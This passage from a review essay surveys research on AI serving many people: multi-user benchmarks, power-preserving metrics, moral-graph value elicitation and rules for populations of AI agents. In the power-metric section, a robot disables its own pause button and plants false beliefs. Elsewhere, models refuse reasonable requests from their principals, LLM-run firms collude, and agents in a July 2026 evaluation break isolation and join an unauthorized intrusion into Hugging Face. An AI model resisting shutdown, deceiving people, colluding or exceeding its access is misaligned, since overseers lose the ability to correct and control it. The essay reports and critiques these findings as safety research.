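The padded letters about the bus depot fit this model if every resident gains by padding their own letter, regardless of what the neighbors do. More obedient assistants would then either leave the problem unchanged or make it worse by padding the letters more skillfully.

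Researchers have started to measure the control side in current AI systems. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks such as selling a used car without revealing the owner's lowest acceptable price. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principals. Prompts and training that reduced one kind of failure tended to increase the other. This is a useful test of loyalty, but two agents with perfect scores could still put both cars on the highway.

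### Tests on language models

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, built Muses-Bench, a set of tests for one AI that serves several users at once. They describe the AI's task as choosing the action a that maximizes

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

where U is how well the action serves each user and w is that user's priority. The AI may choose only among permitted actions. It may not satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, and it may not show private information to people without permission to see it.

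The benchmark has three scenarios. In the first, users give conflicting instructions, as when a chief executive halts a project that an engineer wants to continue. The model has to decide which requests to follow and then carry them out. In the second, the model controls access to confidential information, such as salaries, and some users lie about what they are allowed to see. In the third, the model schedules a meeting for people who may not state all their constraints unless it asks. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of them.

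| Model | Picking requests | Carrying them out | Protecting private information | Helping authorized users | Scheduling meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
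| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The newer models do much better than the older ones, so at least some of these failures are probably temporary. Scheduling was the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 failed a fifth of the time. A high privacy score can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

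To test whether serving several people is a separate skill or the tasks are just hard, Yang and colleagues reran the meetings with the same participants and constraints but with a single organizer who spoke for everyone. The success rates of all four models rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so keeping track of separate people caused much of the difficulty. The pattern did not hold for privacy, where three of the four models leaked more when they were alone with an attacker than when legitimate users were also present.

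The benchmark's most important limit, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests whether a model complies with a priority rule it has been given. They leave combining people's preferences to future work, and they say that the ranking by seniority is a setting of the benchmark, not a recommendation. A model could score 100 on every task without helping a council decide whether a developer's wishes should count for more than a tenant's.

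Models may also have built-in biases about who matters. In one experiment, researchers gave junior employees the highest authority and told the models to ignore job titles. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. An assistant with a similar bias might quietly favor the planning officer over the resident.

### Judging the proposal by the four tests

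This work has clear targets, though someone still has to choose between them. An AI that maximizes the residents' total welfare may make different decisions from one that protects whoever is worst off. Researchers can measure failure by calculating how much welfare a group lost or counting how often a model leaked a secret. They can also vary the intervention, such as the voting rule, the value of β or the model's instructions. Multi-principal assistance therefore passes the first three tests more clearly than most research on society-level alignment.

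There is much less evidence that the results carry over to real settings. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that they applied their methods to fairly simple problems. Sourbut and colleagues used randomly generated games, and Yang and colleagues used simulated users. When Yang and colleagues simulated the users with a weaker model, success at scheduling meetings fell by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute scores may be a poor guide to performance in real offices.

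An experiment with real people would be a natural next step. Researchers could pay volunteers according to which option an AI chooses, with different payments for different people, and would then know each person's true preferences. They could vary how much each volunteer earns directly from their own first action and measure how often people mislead the AI. If honesty increased roughly as the theory predicts, researchers could repeat the experiment with larger groups and more familiar decisions.

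All of this has a narrower goal than collective human control. A shared assistant could give residents exactly what they want while leaving them no way to overrule or replace it. The welfare total does not measure whether they can do either, which is one reason some researchers prefer to measure people's power directly.

### From three neighbors to a state

Skeptics can fairly object that we can learn little about a state or a market from a model of a few people and one decision. A state has courts, parties and officials with interests of their own. In a market, prices change in response to what everyone does, and no single assistant observes the whole system. Adding more residents to the table of ratings would not make it a model of either one.

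The best reply is that impossibility results carry over to large groups even when successful designs do not. Gibbard's theorem holds for three hundred million voters just as it does for three. A national AI that learns what every citizen wants and chooses the best policy therefore cannot be strategyproof unless it restricts people's preferences, penalizes people for misleading it or accepts one of the unattractive rules that Gibbard described. The two-car example likewise shows that making every agent loyal is not enough in general, and it remains a counterexample however large the society is.

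Some positive results also improve with more people and data. Suppose three people want a building of 4, 6 and 8 floors. If the AI takes the average, the person who wants 8 can say 14 and get 8. If it takes the median, the answer stays at 6. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to AI training by taking the median of the labelers' estimated preferences on each feature. They prove that the incentive to lie shrinks as each labeler provides more data, and that the resulting policy approaches the best possible one as both the number of labelers and the amount of data grow.

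This requires that the AI can adjust each feature independently, which real policies often do not allow. It also requires a lot of data. One term in the error bound grows in proportion to the number of people and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes. To keep that term constant while going from 10 people to 100, each person would have to make about 100 times as many comparisons.

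The history of assistance games gives another reason not to dismiss small models, since the one-person version went from fewer than 20 possible goals to 10^400. But the larger version only added more possible designs for a Minecraft house, and the assistant was still helping one person build a house they wanted. Multi-principal models assume that there is a fixed list of people whose wishes count and that the AI will go on serving them. Gradual disempowerment threatens that assumption, because a company that no longer needs its workers has little reason to keep taking their wishes into account.

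## Second proposal: AI that preserves people's power

Some researchers propose that AI should protect what people are able to do, whatever they turn out to want, rather than maximize their welfare. They measure this ability with a power metric, a number that reflects how many different goals a person could attain from their present situation, and how reliably.

This approach avoids having to find out what people want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) doubt that the AI in an assistance game could reliably learn people's goals, because those goals change and different goals can produce the same behavior. A resident who never mentions the footpath may not care about it, or may have stopped expecting the council to listen. An AI that guesses wrong could give the land away, while one that keeps her options open would still be useful if she spoke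 up next year.

### What a person's actions can change

The oldest measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world, meaning how much you learn about what happens next by knowing what the person did:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the actions A. Suppose a passenger presses one of four elevator buttons at random. If each button leads to a different floor, knowing the button removes all 2 bits of uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the elevator ignores the buttons and picks a floor at random, her empowerment is zero, even though she will sometimes arrive at the floor she wanted. Some researchers calculate empowerment from how a person actually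 behaves, and others take the maximum over every way she could behave.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed empowerment as a general guide for how robots should act around people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained assistants to raise a human player's empowerment in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

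The idea also works with language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) observe that a programmer has little influence while typing routine code, because anyone could predict the next few lines. They therefore trained a coding assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate.

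A serious flaw of empowerment is that it counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can turn on one of two control panels for a person who has three moves. One panel has four buttons, one for each thing she might want. The other has seven switches that affect none of those things. With the switches, she can flip any one or none at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the buttons, she can attain one of four goals at one of three moments, or never, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes her empowerment will turn on the switches. A council's assistant could make the same mistake by letting residents design the benches in great detail while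 ignoring everything they wrote about the footpath.

### One person's power

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by building their metric from goals. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the footpath exists. Their robot has a list of goals that a person might have, a model of how the world works, and a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. It never infers which of these goals people have.

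The calculation starts with goal-attainment capability, C, which is a number from 0 to 1 for each goal. C is 1 once the person has attained the goal and 0 if she cannot attain it. Otherwise, it is γ times the average C of the situations that might come next, where γ is slightly less than 1 so that slow routes count for less. If a resident has a 90% chance of securing the footpath in two steps and γ is 0.95, her capability is 0.9 × 0.95², or about 0.81.

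Individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Values of ζ above 1 make unreliable goals count for less. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider natural, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes each attainable with 50% probability, gives log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

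Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from axioms, conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. The axioms for C require only that it depend on the C of the next situations through some increasing function, and they admit that they chose the simplest one for convenience. The axioms for I restrict its formula more. If the labels on goals make no difference and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, I must depend on a sum with one term per goal, given some standard conditions. If discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which situation ranks higher, each term must be a power of C. A preference for reliable goals makes the exponent ζ greater than 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power in two unrelated situations add up.

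### Power shared among several people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where a larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and there is no discounting. If Ana and Ben can each attain any one of four goals for sure, each has 2 bits and P = −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If Ana has sixteen such goals and Ben has one, they have 4 bits and 0 bits, and P = −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. The total is 4 bits in both cases, but the equal split scores much higher.

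| Ana's sure goals | Ben's sure goals | Total bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 19.9 | just below 0 |

Even a million options for Ana cannot make up for Ben having no choice. This form also comes from axioms. One requires P to rise whenever power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the stronger person remains stronger. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, so that the metric responds to people who lack power.

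The protection for Ben weakens as more people stand to gain from his loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that if someone loses their last choice between two options, no gain to k other people who also had two options can make up for it, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Their axioms don't settle how large ξ should be. With ξ = 1, the guarantee covers gains to only one other person, so if two neighbors each go from two options to more than four, P rises even though Ben has lost his last choice. To protect every resident of a city of 100,000 against gains to all the others, ξ would have to be about 17, and P would then depend almost entirely on the situation of the least powerful people.

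### How the robot would behave

The robot also has to plan ahead. In the simplest version, long-term power is

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (2^(−ηP₀) + γ·2^(−ηP₁) + γ²·2^(−ηP₂) + …)

where P₀ is aggregate power now, P₁ is aggregate power one step later, and so on. This γ belongs to the robot and sets how much it values people's later power. Here the axioms allow several forms, and Heitzig and Potham pick ones that penalize uneven power over time and uncertainty about it. The robot then chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects from that action. With β = 5, it chooses an action worth one extra bit 32 times as often as the alternative. They stop short of full maximization because the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

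Many of the consequences are appealing. The robot would offer people a manageable number of options, because a long menu leads to mistakes. The best menu has about six items when ζ is 2 and a person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option that suits her goal as any other single option. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation once before acting. It would also tend to follow helpful social norms and make binding commitments, so that people can plan around its actions.

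Other consequences are worrying. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables even its pause button if it expects her to press it more than about one time in eleven, unless she is very unlikely to destroy the robot.

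Collective human control includes the ability to replace AI systems, so this robot would take away part of what it is supposed to protect. Heitzig and Potham are not sure this behavior is undesirable, since the robot does it only when doing so raises people's power according to L. But L depends on the robot's estimate of how much people need it, and that is the estimate people would most want to be able to overrule. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupt, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it.

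So far the approach has been tested only on a very small scale. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tests it in a small grid where one simulated person stands behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is a good demonstration that aiming to increase someone's power can produce helpful behavior. But with only one person, the experiment could not test the part of the theory about sharing power.

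### When helping one person costs another

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone besides the user is present. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grids with walls, movable boxes and three characters: a user, a bystander, and an assistant that helps only the user. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one.

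To measure harm to the bystander, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, looking three steps ahead at each moment. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant that acts at random. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total is lower with it than with the reference.

They prove that this happens whenever

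η × δ > ε

where η is how much more often the trained assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, δ is the least that each of these actions costs the bystander, and ε is the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. For example, 20 extra actions that cost at least 0.1 bits each will leave the bystander worse off unless other changes give back at least 2 bits. The theorem is close to bookkeeping, but it identifies what researchers would need to count.

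The experiments compared assistants that maximize the user's empowerment with assistants that infer and pursue the user's goal. The table gives the percentage of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
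| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Among the assistants that maximized empowerment, the rate ranged from 27% to 56%, and the more capable ones did not always do more harm. The rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The power to freeze the bystander was disastrous only when the assistant pursued the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the one that maximized empowerment had already accounted for them when it calculated the user's empowerment.

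These percentages compare the trained assistant with a random assistant, not with having no assistant, so a bystander can count as disempowered even though the trained assistant has taken nothing away. In one layout, for example, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it would never help the user, while a random assistant might move it by accident. The percentages also do not measure how much power bystanders lost.

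Yang and colleagues tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user attained fewer goals. A plain sum would also rate Ana having sixteen options and Ben one as highly as each having four. Training an assistant on P in the same grids would show whether Heitzig and Potham's formula does better and how much it hinders the user. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a milder use of their metric, in which an AI could serve its principal in any way that it did not expect to lower people's aggregate power.

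### Models, goals and scale

All of these calculations depend on a model of the world and the people in it. Such a model is easy to supply for a grid with a key and a door, but to calculate whether a resident could save the footpath, the AI would have to predict how the councillors, the developer and her neighbors would respond to her. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce models that are convenient but wrong, leading to "wishful thinking" about what people can do.

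Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no such model. From a service's logs, researchers would calculate how often people attained the goal they were pursuing, p, and how often they would have attained a goal by chance, q. The quantity

p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is a lower limit on how many bits an observer could learn about people's goals by watching what happens to them. If users of a city website succeed 80% of the time and chance would give 20%, the limit is 1.2 bits. If a redesign cut success to 40%, it would drop to about 0.15.

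This would be a useful warning sign, but it requires a record of what each user was trying to do. The limit also concerns how much outcomes reveal about users' goals, not whether users get what they want. In another of their examples, two versions of a service each reveal 0.9 bits about the user's goal, but one gives users what they want 90% of the time, while the other has its buttons swapped and never does. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore also check the success rate.

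The list of goals matters as much as the model. Suppose a resident can have any of 64 bench designs but has no say over the footpath. If the list has a separate goal for each design, she has 6 bits of power. If she could only decide whether the footpath stays, she would have 1 bit. Listing many trivial goals therefore creates the same problem as the useless switches. The robot can't give the footpath extra weight, because one of the axioms requires I to ignore which goals are which. Heitzig and Potham recognize that people can describe some goals in many more variations than others. They consider treating every state of the world as a possible goal, but the measured power would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

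They also discuss a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals that people probably have. This would help with the footpath, but the robot would again have to guess what people want, which the metric was meant to avoid. *Who's in Charge?* goes further in that direction by defining empowerment through a person's own values, so it does not count losing a skill as disempowering in itself. A power metric would count the loss if it left the person able to attain fewer goals.

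Researchers have made more progress scaling up estimates of empowerment than of goal-based power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from the text of an AI agent's interactions. In two small games where empowerment could also be calculated directly, the estimated and calculated rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The paper then applies the method to web browsing and other tools. However, it measures the empowerment of AI agents, not people, and empowerment is the measure that favors the useless switches. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating their own metrics in larger settings, but it does not appear to be out yet. In their 2025 paper, they were unsure whether the second stage of their learning method would reliably settle on an answer.

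### Whether individual power adds up to collective control

A deeper problem, which larger computers would not solve, is that P depends only on the power of separate individuals. Much of what people can do about their institutions requires them to act together.

Applying the formulas to a vote gives an awkward result. Suppose 10,001 residents vote on whether to keep the footpath, and the only possible goals are keeping it and removing it. The robot averages over everything the other residents might want, so it treats each of their votes as a coin toss. One resident's vote matters only if the other 10,000 split evenly, which happens about 0.8% of the time. She therefore gets her way about 50.4% of the time, whichever side she is on. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, her power over this question is log₂(2 × 0.504²), or about −0.98 bits.

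If an AI canceled the vote and tossed a coin, she would get her way 50% of the time and her power would be −1 bit, almost the same as with the vote. If the AI instead announced that the footpath would go, one outcome would be certain and the other impossible, so her power would be log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. The same is true of every other resident, so P is highest when the AI makes the decision and nobody has a say. This happens because the preference for reliability gives one certain outcome more weight than a roughly even chance of each. The vote would give a higher P than the announcement only if ζ were below about 1.01.

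If the city lost its vote, its residents would lose collective control over the footpath, whatever the metric showed. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention a possible fix, calculating the power of groups as well as individuals. If the 10,001 residents were treated as a single agent that can agree on what it wants, the vote would let them choose either outcome with certainty. They would have 1 bit of power with the vote and none without it.

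Counting groups would be much harder than counting people, since even 20 residents can form more than a million groups. The robot would also have to identify which groups can agree and act together, which is part of what Kulveit hopes a theory of hierarchical agency will explain. Researchers could begin before the theory is complete by simulating a town of a few dozen voters and looking for a metric that ranks a working vote above both a coin toss and an announcement.

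## Third proposal: designing AI and institutions together

The first two proposals change the AI but leave the institutions around it unchanged. The resident near the bus depot padded her letter because planning policy recognizes flood risk and heritage as grounds for objection, and a better assistant would not change that policy. Edelman and colleagues propose co-alignment, in which the assistant and the policy would change together. They call the goal full-stack alignment because they picture society as a stack, with individuals at the bottom and apps, companies, markets and regulators above them.

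They argue that information about what people care about is lost as it passes from individuals up through institutions. In their social media example, the user's wish for connection has become a revenue figure by the time it reaches the stock market, and each layer responds only to the number it receives. People can also lose the ability to discuss shared goals. Once politicians focus on test scores, parents and voters argue about how to raise them, and rarely about whether schools produce creative or well-rounded citizens. Correction is slow because elections and regulation take years. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, which announced the research program, gives similar examples from health care, where a patient's well-being turns into billable procedures, and from work, where pride in a craft turns into performance indicators.

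The examples are plausible, but they don't show how much information each layer loses. Researchers could find out by adapting the measurement suggested for the bus depot to the figures that managers and regulators use.

### The case against preferences and plain text

Economists and AI developers often represent what a person wants as a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Edelman and colleagues object that an ordering inferred from behavior mixes values with habits, addictions and social pressure. In such an ordering, scrolling until 2 a.m. out of compulsion can look the same as enjoying a conversation with an old friend. Economists have tried to correct for this by ignoring choices made under addiction or without full information. But somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and the ordering provides no basis for that decision.

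An ordering also leaves out reasons. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because it puts human dignity first. The two groups could argue and perhaps agree, but their orderings make the dispute look like a difference in taste. Orderings also handle social meaning badly. People bow to show respect, but a model built from private preferences can only represent this as a taste for bowing or as a way to get something else.

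The usual alternative is to write values down in ordinary language and let a language model interpret them. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could follow that instruction by giving the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the concepts. If the developer adds "be safe" after an accident, the chatbot may start refusing every medical question. Values written this way can also be slogans or vague wishes, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from one public consultation on a chatbot's rules.

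This criticism applies to bare text. Edelman and colleagues exempt law because courts have precedents and procedures for interpreting legal texts. They report no experiment comparing a model guided by structured values with the same model guided by a well-written document, so the size of the advantage from structured values is unknown.

Their alternative is a thick model of value, a structured representation of values and norms that records what supports them, not only which option someone prefers. It has to meet three requirements:

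1. It resists distortion. It can tell a resident's lasting concern for the footpath from a heritage argument that her assistant suggested.
2. It represents shared values and norms, such as a neighborhood where children can safely walk to school.
3. It generalizes, so that officials could apply what residents said about this footpath to a plan that nobody asked them about.

### How a moral graph is made

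Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present the most developed thick model in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They invented a procedure called moral graph elicitation, which collects values from many people and records which values those people consider wiser in which situations. They tried it with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation.

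Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a hard choice in their own life or a person they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to.

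The chatbot turned the answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, if you were choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, the card would list whether the two of you can talk intimately there, but not whether it is open, because checking that doesn't reflect your values. GPT-4 merged cards that described the same value.

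Klingefjord and colleagues then compared the values. They call value A wiser than value B in some context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This can happen because A clarifies what was important about B, or because A balances B with something else that matters. The researchers used GPT-4 to find pairs of values that might be related in this way and to write a short story for each pair about someone who moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in them had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values.

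For example, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because both values aim at a child's growth and curiosity serves it better. They did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, where a switch would only be a change of focus.

The researchers used PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, to find the winning values. Suppose participants judge A wiser than both X and Y, and judge D wiser than A. A has won two comparisons and D only one, but PageRank passes each value's score to the values judged wiser than it, so D also benefits from A's wins over X and Y. With the usual settings, D gets 41% of the total score, A gets 34%, and X and Y get 12.5% each. People can therefore build on each other's judgments, much as an employer can follow a chain of referrals to a candidate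 few people know. The drawback is that a single doubtful comparison near the top can decide the winner.

### What the trial found

The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. About 97% of participants arrived at a values card. Afterwards, 89% said the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's comments. The moral graph scored higher on every legitimacy question they report.

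The PageRank ranking showed some sign of favoring values held by people with relevant experience. Among 60 participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more comparisons came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

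Participants were as likely to endorse values from a different scenario (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize, but it could also mean that the cards were so general that they suited almost any question.

GPT-4's role is the biggest weakness. It conducted the interviews, chose which values to compare and wrote stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple check would be to show half the participants a story in which the same person makes the opposite change. If majorities approved of both stories, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom.

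The one full interview they publish shows a related problem. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder, and the chatbot eventually offered her a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". Her condition does not appear on the card, even though the trial was meant to produce a target for a model that serves everyone. Settling disagreements this way will make agreement look wider than it is.

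The trial also left out the last step, training a model on the graph to see whether it behaves better. All the participants were American, so nobody knows whether the method would find as much agreement in a country such as Nigeria or China.

### Five uses, mostly on paper

Edelman and colleagues describe five areas in which they would use thick models. The first three concern AI agents and the last two concern institutions.

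| Area | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that help people act on their values | Values cards, and a demonstration in which GPT-4 used them to advise a parent | Assistants that reliably tell lasting values from passing wants |
| Agents that follow social norms | Simulated agents that learn norms from others' behavior, and models of how people reach agreements | Moderators that recognize when members of a minority are reclaiming a slur |
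| Negotiation between AI agents | Early ideas about how to check a negotiator's integrity | Agents that win trust by committing themselves to values |
| An economy that rewards what people find meaningful | A design for AI intermediaries between consumers and companies | Contracts that pay companies for improving customers' lives |
| Democratic regulation that keeps up with AI | The moral graph from 500 Americans | AI representatives that negotiate for the public in real time |

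The paper's table comparing approaches describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Most of the work it lists concerns how to represent values or how an AI agent should reason about them. The paper gives no example of a company, market or government that has changed its rules to use a thick model, which is a serious gap in a proposal whose main claim is that AI and institutions have to change together.

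### Rules for populations of AI agents

Other researchers have started with an institution whose members are AI agents. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) assume that capable agents may pretend to accept the values their developers train into them. They therefore propose leaving the agents' values alone and governing the agents with public rules that make bad behavior unprofitable.

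The rules take the form of a governance graph. Its points are the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its arrows are the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing. A public document called the manifest lists the rules and penalties. A program called the Oracle checks the agents' public behavior for violations, and another called the Controller applies only the penalties in the manifest.

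If the penalty for breaking a rule is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking it, no agent can profit by breaking it alone. Since detection is uncertain and collusion involves several agents, the condition for preventing collusion is

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the probability that the Oracle catches the agents and S is the penalty if it does.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) first tested the idea in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. In their simulated market, two AI-run firms repeatedly decide how much to make of two products, and the price of each product falls as its output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply. The firms can collude without communicating if each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival.

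An earlier study of the same kind of market illustrates the incentive to collude. Each firm pays 40 per unit for its cheaper product and 50 for the other, and the price is 100 minus half the total output. Competing firms would charge about 63 and earn about 1,444 each per round. If they divide the market, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800, about 356 more. Suppose the Oracle catches them half the time and a fine is the only penalty. A fine of 35% of the round's profit would cost a colluding firm 315 on average, which is too little to deter it, but a fine of 75% would cost 675, which is enough. The fines in the experiment started at 35% and rose to 75% and then 100%.

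Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with a market with no rules and with one in which each firm's instructions included a written ban on collusion. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
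| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph reduced the average score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played against itself.

This is the strongest experimental result behind the proposal, but it shows less than the table suggests. The collusion score measures how far the firms specialize and how concentrated each market is, and the Oracle checks for the same signs. The result therefore shows that firms avoid what they are fined for, but not that customers paid less. Total profits fell by 16%, partly because of the fines. Suspension, the last resort, is an odd remedy in a market with two firms because it gives the other firm a temporary monopoly, though the Controller used it only 12 times.

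Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to check than agents, because 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs that might misbehave together, whereas researchers have to check the governance graph only once. But part of that check is whether penalties exceed the gains from cheating, and those gains can grow as agents become more capable or find new partners. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the check whenever the population of agents changed much.

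An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can find partners quickly. About 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Together they solved problems that a single agent probably could not have. About 700 of them also took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation.

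Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, uses the incident to distinguish collective capability (what a group of agents can achieve) from collective alignment (whether the group keeps to the purposes and limits that people set). Better coordination improved capability but damaged alignment. Törnberg proposes seven design principles, drawn mostly from research on human institutions. They include appeals against decisions, reviewers who don't share the same errors, rewards for correcting mistakes, and human authority over goals.

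Törnberg would test such rules by giving identical groups of agents the same tasks and resources but different rules. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that puts several of the principles into practice. For example, an agent's operator earns the right to submit papers by providing adequate reviews. The paper describes the experiments but reports no results.

The two accounts differ most over who controls the rules. A governance graph would enforce a cartel's rules as effectively as it would a consumer protection law, and it provides no way to choose between them. Törnberg leaves that choice to people, who must answer to those affected, but accepts that an experiment can show only whether agents follow their objectives, not whether those objectives are legitimate. Neither account measures whether people can steer an institution made up of other people, so even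 complete success would establish only part of collective human control.

### Whether thick models smuggle in a theory of the good

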